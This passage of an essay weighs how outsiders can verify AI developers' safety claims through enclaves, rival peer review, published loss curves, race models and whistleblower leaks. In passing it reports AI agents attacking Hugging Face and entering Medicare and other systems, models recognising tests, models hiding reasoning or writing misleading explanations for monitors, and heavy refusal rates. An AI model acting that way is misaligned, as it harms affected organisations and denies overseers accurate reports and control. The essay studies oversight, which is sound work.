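These methods can prove that a given test gave a given result on a given model, but not that the test was the right one, that the tested model is the one in use, or that staff followed the rules.

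| Safety claim | What computation could establish | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | The secret model's score on a secret test, using an enclave | Whether the test brought out the model's best performance |
| The model behaves safely in tests | That the published answers came from the committed model, using an enclave or a proof | Whether it behaves the same way elsewhere |
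| Training did not reward deception | That the developer hasn't changed its training records, using commitments | Whether the records are complete and what they mean |
| Staff monitor the model and act on alerts | That the developer hasn't changed its alert logs, using commitments | Whether the monitors missed anything and staff responded properly |

An enclave will run a weak test as reliably as a good one, and a model that recognises tests may still recognise one there. If the questions are secret, the public can't judge their quality. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an accreditation body to assess evaluators. This would again require a human reader, who would examine the evaluator instead of the developer.

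Developers could also submit a safer model for audit than the one they use. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues use a second enclave to serve the model to customers. It loads only a model whose fingerprint matches the audited one, and signs each answer to link it to the audit result. If the fingerprint covered the safeguards, this would reveal a last-minute change like OpenAI's update to GPT-5.5's safeguards, but it couldn't show whether the change was an improvement. It would also reveal nothing about other copies that the developer runs internally, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI chips that could prove that a developer ran particular tests at regular intervals during training, which would cover some models before release.

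Checking by computation helps least with claims about company practices. If OpenAI had made a cryptographic commitment to its logs on 27 June, when on-call staff let the test continue despite an alert, an investigator could have confirmed that the company hadn't changed the record of the alert afterwards. The investigator would still have had to ask the staff why they dismissed the alert.

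## Sharing secrets with rivals and with the public

A developer's competitors employ many of the people best able to interpret its records. These people have trained similar models and seen similar monitors fail, so they would recognise an excuse that an academic might accept. Planned Obsolescence argues that researchers at rival companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to object when a developer violates the spirit of a rule.

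Rivals can make the most use of a developer's secrets, including which training methods have failed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without the advantages of following. They can train on American models' answers, use methods that others have already proved, and pick up ideas from blog posts, spies and San Francisco house parties. If followers gain about seven months this way, a developer that opened its records to a rival could give away a good deal more.

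### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and in late August both published the results. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The two companies reported that they tested each other's models through an API, the connection that paying customers' software uses. Each relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests. This gave them more access than an ordinary customer has, but much less than an embedded evaluator has. Neither company examined the other's weights, training records or internal monitoring. The tests also left out GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released at the time.

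The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports mixed results. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, better aligned than its own models. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed little resistance when testers asked for help planning terrorist attacks, designing biological weapons or making drugs. OpenAI found that Claude followed complex instructions well but was more vulnerable than OpenAI's models to some jailbreaks. In tests of whether models make things up, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

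Anthropic's praise of o3 is especially believable because Anthropic had a commercial reason not to give it. OpenAI's complaint about Claude's refusals calls for more caution, because OpenAI benefits from making a competitor look unhelpful and because a model that declines to answer also makes fewer false statements. Both companies warned that these were artificial stress tests. Anthropic added that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, particularly in tasks that used external tools.

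The exercise showed that rivals could criticise each other in public without the arrangement collapsing. It was an easy case, though, because the models were already on sale, so a bad finding could embarrass the developer but couldn't delay a launch.

Anthropic was more cautious about other uses of its models. That August it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A contract can easily separate these uses from others, but the distinction is hard to enforce because an engineer can learn from a model's answers whatever the stated purpose of the questions.

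### Musk's proposal for peer review

In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, proposed that leading developers test one another's models before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that Musk wanted competitors to have a week or two of early access and to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. The government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a serious problem that others had raised. According to CNA, Musk proposed this because he thinks rival developers are better placed than governments to identify technical risks.

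This would go well beyond current practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, shares information about vulnerabilities and threats. Its members don't share unreleased models, and xAI doesn't belong to it. Two weeks would give reviewers about ten working days, half the minimum an independent evaluation often needs, according to the field's voluntary standard. Experienced rivals might work faster than other evaluators, but they would have to take staff away from their own models.

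The most obvious obstacle is that a reviewer could copy the new model by training its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The developer could limit the number of questions and check them for suspicious patterns, but checking them would reveal the reviewer's tests. Even a reviewer that copied nothing would learn what the developer was about to release and could time its own launch to match.

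A rival might also exaggerate a problem to delay a competitor. Musk has been fighting OpenAI in court, and he acknowledged that he and Sam Altman would have to put aside their differences. The independent reviewer in the earlier example passes 95% of true safety claims and 30% of false ones. Suppose a hostile rival is equally skilled but rejects half of the claims it would otherwise have passed, whether true or false. People could still trust its approval, which would raise belief in a claim from 60% to 83%, because the extra rejections affect true and false claims in the same proportion. But its rejection would lower belief only to about 48%, compared with 10% for the independent reviewer, so people would have to check its complaints.

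If rivals went easy on each other, the effect would be the opposite. A company that reviews a competitor in March may need that competitor's approval in June, so both could learn to keep their criticism mild. An approval would then mean little, as it does when a developer can make a reviewer's bad findings look clean. Readers would rarely know whether two companies were feuding or getting along, so the two dangers don't cancel out. An independent expert could help by checking a rival's complaints before anyone acted on them.

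American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which makes some versions of the plan risky. Companies could probably test each other's models lawfully if they didn't discuss prices, customers or business plans. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to hold back a model until rivals approved it would be harder to defend, because it would let competitors keep a product from customers.

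A safety motive might not make such a deal legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Musk's plan reduces this problem because the government would hold the power to stop a release, and competitors would only raise concerns. However, a company that always waited for its competitors' approval might come close to the kind of agreement the law forbids.

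### OpenAI publishes a guarded number

A developer that publishes a secret informs its rivals and the public at the same time. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times.

Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text or code that it did not see in training. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, the log-perplexity over N tokens is

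$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A model that gave the right token a 50% chance the first time and a 25% chance the second would score 1.04, the average of 0.69 and 1.39. A model that was always certain and right would score zero, but no model can do that on real text because some of what people write is unpredictable. Nobody knows how low the score can go.

OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own internal code. It tests base models, which have been pretrained to predict a huge body of text but not yet trained to reason at length or act as assistants. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from about 37% to 47%.

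Pachocki argues that small improvements in prediction bring large and unexpected new abilities. When OpenAI upgraded to the model that scored about 0.76, he writes, it began producing groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between scores of 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

He therefore proposed common limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for instance by using a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought. PYMNTS points out that he named no first limit and no date.

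### What OpenAI gained by giving up a secret

Pachocki admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The admission probably made him more credible, because people have more reason to believe a company is serious about cooperation if it has already given something up for it.

But OpenAI loses about the same amount by publishing the chart whether its models are safe or dangerous, so publishing it is hardly evidence that they are safe. It is better evidence that OpenAI wants common limits, because a company that planned to ignore those limits would get little in return for informing its rivals.

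OpenAI may also have had selfish reasons. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that the company wanted to stay in the news and set the standard its rivals would have to follow. The chart also shows a steep improvement in 2026, which may help OpenAI with investors. But it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI might have started the chart later if it had only wanted to impress people.

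Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted by TheZvi, argued that the figures can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish them. If he is right, the disclosure is weaker evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, but other developers also have less reason to keep their own figures secret. He may be wrong, because a company can choose to publish sensitive figures and accept the loss. Even if he is right about OpenAI, similar figures could reveal more about another company's methods.

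Outsiders can't verify the figures, because the test uses code that OpenAI keeps private. Even if the figures are exact, they measure ability, and a model that predicts code better may be more dangerous. They don't show whether training rewarded deception or whether staff respond to alerts. People could at most use them to decide when to demand stronger evidence of safety. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers also pointed out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

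Comparing companies is harder still, because a model's score depends on both the text and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer treats a word as a single token and its model gives that token a 25% chance, for a score of 1.39. Another tokenizer splits the same word into two tokens, and its model gives each one a 50% chance. Both models give the whole word a 25% chance, but the second averages 0.69 per token, which looks twice as good. Developers could avoid this by dividing the total score by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. They would still need to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

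The same problem could affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. TheZvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

### How other developers replied

In response, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said that the company's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is unusually direct because Microsoft used the same tokenizer and, with OpenAI's permission, the same test set. Suleyman called this access a special case, but it suggests that OpenAI could let an independent evaluator use the test too. Still, Microsoft measured its own model, so its result doesn't confirm OpenAI's numbers.

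Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, took longer to reply. TheZvi had urged Anthropic to publish its figures, but thought securities law might prevent this until 14 December because the company had recently listed its shares. Its silence was therefore not necessarily a sign of bad results. On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and said he was "responding in kind". Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because Anthropic measures its models on its own data and in its own units.

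Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but thought log-perplexity (which he mostly calls pretraining loss) would make a poor limit on its own, mainly because it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its base model's score. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the numbers.

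| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also warned that developers could cheat at almost no cost by changing their training so that the score got worse while the model stayed as strong. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that ignore their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks helped cause some of its recent incidents.

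The two scientists disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had listed the gains from reasoning as a weakness of his measure and proposed combining it with others. Kaplan suggested tracking the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wanted outside auditors inside companies, and a delay before developers use a new frontier model to build its successor. Most of these proposals would require a developer to reveal more than one number.

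Kaplan's post also shows how much rivals can learn from a safety disclosure. Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Anthropic also revealed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations each, less than many people had assumed. Most readers can't use that figure, but a competitor that had planned to win by buying more chips might decide to work on efficiency instead.

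### Whether rivals should know who is ahead

Such disclosures could make developers more careful or make them hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model in which better-informed competitors take more risk.

Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has an ability x, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

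Suppose every team knows every other team's ability, and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the team behind can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then worth about s − Δ to that team. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is the better choice whenever es is greater than Δ, so the leader can safely choose no more than

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

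up to the maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is total, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.4.

When teams know nobody's ability, including their own, each of n teams chooses the maximum ability divided by ne, again up to 1. For two teams with total enmity, the model gives these chances of disaster:

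| Maximum ability | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

If a team doesn't know where it stands in the race, cutting safety slightly gives it only a slightly better chance of winning. If it knows it is just behind, it can work out exactly how large a cut would win the race. When ability varies more widely, the teams are less often close together, so the risk falls, but in these examples the risk is always lowest when teams don't know where they stand.

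The result depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager instead assume that better performance makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They call a race more decisive if a small lead raises the chance of victory by more, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

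They also find that a team that learns it is far ahead has room to be careful, and a team that learns it is far behind gains little by taking risks. But two teams that learn they are nearly level have more reason to cut corners. Publishing a chart can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the competitors turn out to be. Under this theory, Microsoft's announcement that it is level with one of OpenAI's recent models is the sort of news that should worry people most.

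Both models are about knowing who is ahead, so they don't justify hiding a safety method. A rival that can easily copy a good monitor gives up less speed to be safe. The models also assume that each team chooses its own level of safety and that nobody can stop it from choosing too little. If developers agreed to Pachocki's limits and could check that everyone kept to them, a team just behind the leader couldn't win by taking risks that the limits ruled out. Checking would be hard while each company measures itself on data that only it can see.

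### Opening up the research or the models

Two proposals from 2026 would give rivals much more than a chart. The more radical is total research transparency, part of a plan by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Under the plan, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, and everyone could see anything an AI researcher could see, including training code and designs. Outsiders could also run any experiment that a company's researchers could. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

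The plan's main advantage is that outsiders wouldn't have to know in advance what to ask for. Planned Obsolescence, drawing on its author's work on METR's Frontier Risk Report, argues that scientists could notice unexpected dangers and discuss them with anyone from the first day. If they agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could check who was still doing it. They would also be more likely to discover that a company had trained a model to secretly serve the company's interests, which matters if governments and armies rely on the model.

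The same essay acknowledges that open research would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Its author thinks countries will probably settle for outside auditing instead. Open research could also help people outside the deal who don't intend to follow its rules.

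The other proposal, internal model transparency, would let developers keep their training methods secret, but once they started using a model internally, they would have to let researchers at rival companies use it too. The main purpose is to weaken the incentive to automate AI research. If Anthropic built a model that was very good at writing code, Google DeepMind could use it as well, so Anthropic would gain less by being first.

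This rule would also improve safety checks, as a side benefit. The main model behind the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only, so no outsider could have tested it beforehand. Under this rule, safety teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have found the problem before the attack. But they would have seen only how the model behaved, not how OpenAI had trained it or which alerts its staff had dismissed.

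A single country could adopt the rule without a treaty, although Chinese companies could then keep their own models private. The proposal's supporters admit that it would probably speed up AI progress at first, by helping companies that had fallen behind compete again. Companies would still have a strong reason to automate programming, because customers pay for it. A developer might give its rivals a weakened copy or charge them an absurd price. Cryptographic fingerprints could help show that two companies were using the same model, but officials would still have to find out which models a company was using in secret.

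In Armstrong's model, the rule would affect safety in two opposing ways. Sharing AI models would narrow the leader's lead over its rivals, which makes the leader less careful. But the losers could use the winner's model, so companies would mind losing less. This lower "enmity" makes everyone more careful. If sharing halved both the lead and the enmity, the leader would choose the same level of safety as before. Total research transparency would narrow the lead even further, but its supporters rely on governments to ban dangerous practices once everyone can see them, not on companies to choose safety for themselves.

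## Leaks, dismissals and the credibility of safety claims

An employee who thinks a safety claim is false can show the evidence to a journalist without the developer's permission. The developer can't limit or redact a leak beforehand, so it may reveal what the company left out. But the leaker chooses what to pass on, usually stays anonymous and may know only some of the facts. For example, an engineer who sends a reporter an alarming message about a broken monitor may not know that a colleague repaired the monitor the next morning.

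Journalists can ask for more documents and ask the company to respond to the claims, but they can't search its logs. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed the report and OpenAI's reply that it had not disbanded the team. According to the article, existing teams had taken over the work, which the company called streamlining. The two sides may be describing the same reorganisation. An outsider would want to know how many people still assessed catastrophic risks and whether they could delay a release, but can't learn either from a dispute over the word "disbanded".

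### How much a leak should change belief

In the earlier example, an independent reviewer's clean report raised belief in a safety claim from 60% to 83%. Out of 100 such claims, the reviewer passed 57 true ones and 12 false ones. Suppose an internal document then leaks, of a kind that would surface for 10% of the true claims the reviewer passed and 40% of the false ones. That would be about 5.7 true claims and 4.8 false ones, so belief would fall to about 54%, which is lower than before the review.

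This assumes the document is four times as likely to leak if the claim is false as if it is true. But people at large companies write worried emails about safe products too. If the leak were only one and a half times as likely when the claim was false, belief in the claim would fall to about 76%.

A leaker can also release only the most alarming messages, just as a seller can report only the best findings. Readers rarely know how many messages the leaker looked through.

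### What silence is worth

People also learn something when nobody leaks. Suppose they start out 60% confident in a claim, true claims never produce a leak, and staff would expose a false claim half the time. Out of 100 such claims, people would hear nothing about the 60 true ones and 20 of the 40 false ones, so silence would raise their confidence to 75%. If fear cut the chance of exposure to 10%, they would hear nothing about 36 of the false claims, and silence would raise their confidence only to about 63%.

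| Chance that staff would expose a false claim | Belief after silence, starting from 60% | Belief after silence, starting from 83% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 83% |
| 10% | 63% | 84% |
| 25% | 67% | 86% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 94% | 98% |

A developer that makes its staff afraid to speak up loses some credibility even if it has nothing to hide, because outsiders can no longer treat the staff's silence as much evidence that its safety claims are true. Their silence is also not evidence against problems that nobody inside has noticed.

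Leaks sometimes cast doubt on true safety claims, and fear of dismissal can make these misleading leaks harder to tell from honest ones. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true, 5% of the true claims produce a misleading leak, and staff expose half of the false ones. Readers would see three misleading leaks and 20 accurate ones, so a leak would lower their confidence that a claim is true from 60% to 13%. If fear cut the accurate leaks to four but didn't deter the misleading ones, a leak would lower their confidence only to 43%. Fear could have this effect if the people most willing to risk dismissal were those who already had a grudge.

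### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, outsiders had less reason than they realised to take the silence of OpenAI's former employees as a sign that they had no complaints. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

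OpenAI kept its ban on criticism secret, so people could mistake its former employees' silence for approval. If the ban had been public, they could have discounted that silence. Someone who weighed it using the 50% row of the table might have needed a figure of 10% or lower.

Sam Altman said that the provision on cancelling equity should never have existed and that he had not known about it, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers*. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read those terms. OpenAI soon released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

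Daniel Kokotajlo, who later argued against building AGI in secret, had already left OpenAI and said he had given up equity to remain free to criticise the company, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. His willingness to give up equity is good evidence that he believed his criticism, though not that it was correct.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* lists their demands, including an end to bans on criticism, an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, and freedom to warn the public without retaliation. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

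Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, but one would expect people who took their confidentiality agreements seriously to leave details out. They could either give the public a general warning, which is hard to check, or break their promises.

OpenAI had dismissed two researchers that April, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing sensitive details. TheZvi's *OpenAI #8* acknowledged that the public had to rely mainly on his account. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him for raising security concerns.

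### The three dismissals in 2026

A similar dispute began on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The same day, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

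*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been the contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, that Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

A later Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what came before. The three said they had warned colleagues about new model designs that could make AI systems more capable but harder to understand or control. In August, Balesni and others proposed that companies agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't see. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared it, without company secrets, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one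 of the Hugging Face investigators, and says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

On 1 September The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

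The security staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with the outside researcher to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings and dismissed them. Balesni and Korbak told the Journal that OpenAI's leaders had cited the disappearing messages as a reason. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

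Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. A leaker would want to delete messages, but Korbak says setting them to disappear is a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that someone leaked a secret, and that 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent colleagues use the setting. Finding it should raise their estimate only to about 27%. OpenAI could still reasonably object to the setting, since a company that lets staff talk to evaluators may want a record of what its staff said, and the deleted messages might also have cleared the researchers.

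Each of the three gives a different account of what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied in public that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies doing so and calls the stated reason a pretext.
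- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had received access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she says, and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, but the company has not said publicly what was.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to the company. They denied being The Information's source and said they had followed the working norms of the time. They had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly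 with researchers elsewhere. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable. It gave no details of the alleged breach, saying it generally kept employment matters private. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

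Outsiders still don't know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or which rules they broke. They also don't know who told The Information about Astra. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information, and METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals.

OpenAI may have strong evidence that it can't publish without revealing the model designs it wants to protect. Its investigators may also have been wrong. Balesni said part of him hoped the explanation was a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Or both sides may be partly right, if the researchers broke rules that OpenAI enforced more strictly against them than against others. To judge between these explanations, an independent reviewer would need to read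 the investigation's findings and compare the case with how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal or kept access they no longer needed.

The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or restricting its work with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but for a narrower study than METR had proposed. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the dispute affected the study's scope.

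The dismissals could make employees' silence less informative, even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Remaining employees don't know exactly what their former colleagues did wrong, so a cautious person may avoid permitted conversations as well as forbidden ones. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He isn't a neutral witness, but evaluators could check his account by interviewing employees privately. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is happening, which would remove one of the main benefits of having evaluators inside the company.

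OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three researchers, by publishing rules on what employees may tell evaluators and which messaging tools they may use. Korbak has asked for clear rules of this kind. By the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

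### How the facts come out

AI companies are not alone in deciding what the public learns about their safety incidents. Hugging Face's own disclosure showed this, and journalists and employees have also forced facts into the open. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, therefore goes too far in taking the dismissals as evidence that the companies have sole control.

Google confirmed intrusions by its Gemini models after a press report. This is good evidence that the intrusions happened, because a company has little reason to admit to something so embarrassing if it isn't true. The confirmation is weaker evidence of openness than an unprompted announcement, such as Anthropic's disclosure of its own models' break-ins. Google might have planned to announce the intrusions anyway, but people who learned of them from the press can't know whether it had.

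OpenAI delayed telling Australia that its agents had gained access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Delaying notice to the organisation responsible for a system does more harm than delaying a public report, because the organisation can't secure the system or look for damage until it knows about the access. KJZZ reported that OpenAI has spent recent months reviewing its agents' activity and notifying affected organisations, so in some cases it may have discovered the access late. Outsiders can tell a slow investigation from a slow disclosure only if they know when the company first had good evidence and when it told the victim. Developers could publish both dates for every incident.

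Public pressure can help even when nobody leaks anything. Three days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) published part of a list by the security company Penligent of eight things OpenAI had not yet disclosed. The missing details included which models took part, how they had left OpenAI's systems and what they had accessed. OpenAI and the outside investigators provided several of these details in August. A specific list makes it easier to see what a company leaves out of its next report.

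Leaks can also help people estimate how much a company hasn't disclosed. Suppose a developer has disclosed 20 incidents, and reporters working from other sources find 10, including five on the developer's list. The list includes half of the incidents the reporters found, so a rough guess is that it includes half of all incidents, which would make the total about 40. The true number would probably be higher if the same conspicuous incidents tend to reach both lists, and lower if reporters mainly look for incidents the company hasn't disclosed.

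On 24 November Axios published a much broader warning, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources said these models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy monitors. Employees were debating whether to keep future models internal and whether to train new ones at all.

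With so many sources, the report is unlikely to rest on one person's grudge. But if two dozen people heard about the same test, their accounts aren't independent evidence. The two companies also employ thousands of people, so a reporter might find two dozen worried employees even if most of their colleagues disagreed. The sources disagreed with each other about whether the problems could be fixed. Readers would learn more from the details of one failed test than from another anonymous source saying the models were dangerous.

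The companies' replies, as Mills quotes them, did not deny the main claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that an unreleased model can still be dangerous, and that it might accept a slower pace despite the cost. It also pointed to a recent model whose pretraining it had delayed to improve security. The lack of a denial makes the report somewhat more believable, since both companies had a strong reason to correct a serious error. But a company may also avoid discussing unreleased models because any answer could reveal something to a rival.

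Employees have given similar warnings under their own names. More than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for slower development, according to KJZZ. The dismissed researchers say nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition that month for an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. A signature is stronger evidence of sincere concern than an anonymous quotation because it exposes the signatory to retaliation. Signing doesn't require employees to reveal a secret, so it gives readers few facts to check.

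Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time in premarket trading on the day of the Axios report, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The timing doesn't show that the report caused the fall. Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Sworn testimony would let legislators ask which models and tests the employees meant, and a witness who knowingly lied could face prosecution.

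### What the law protects

US trade secret law gives employees, contractors and consultants immunity from liability if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity doesn't excuse someone who illegally breaks into a system to obtain the secret.

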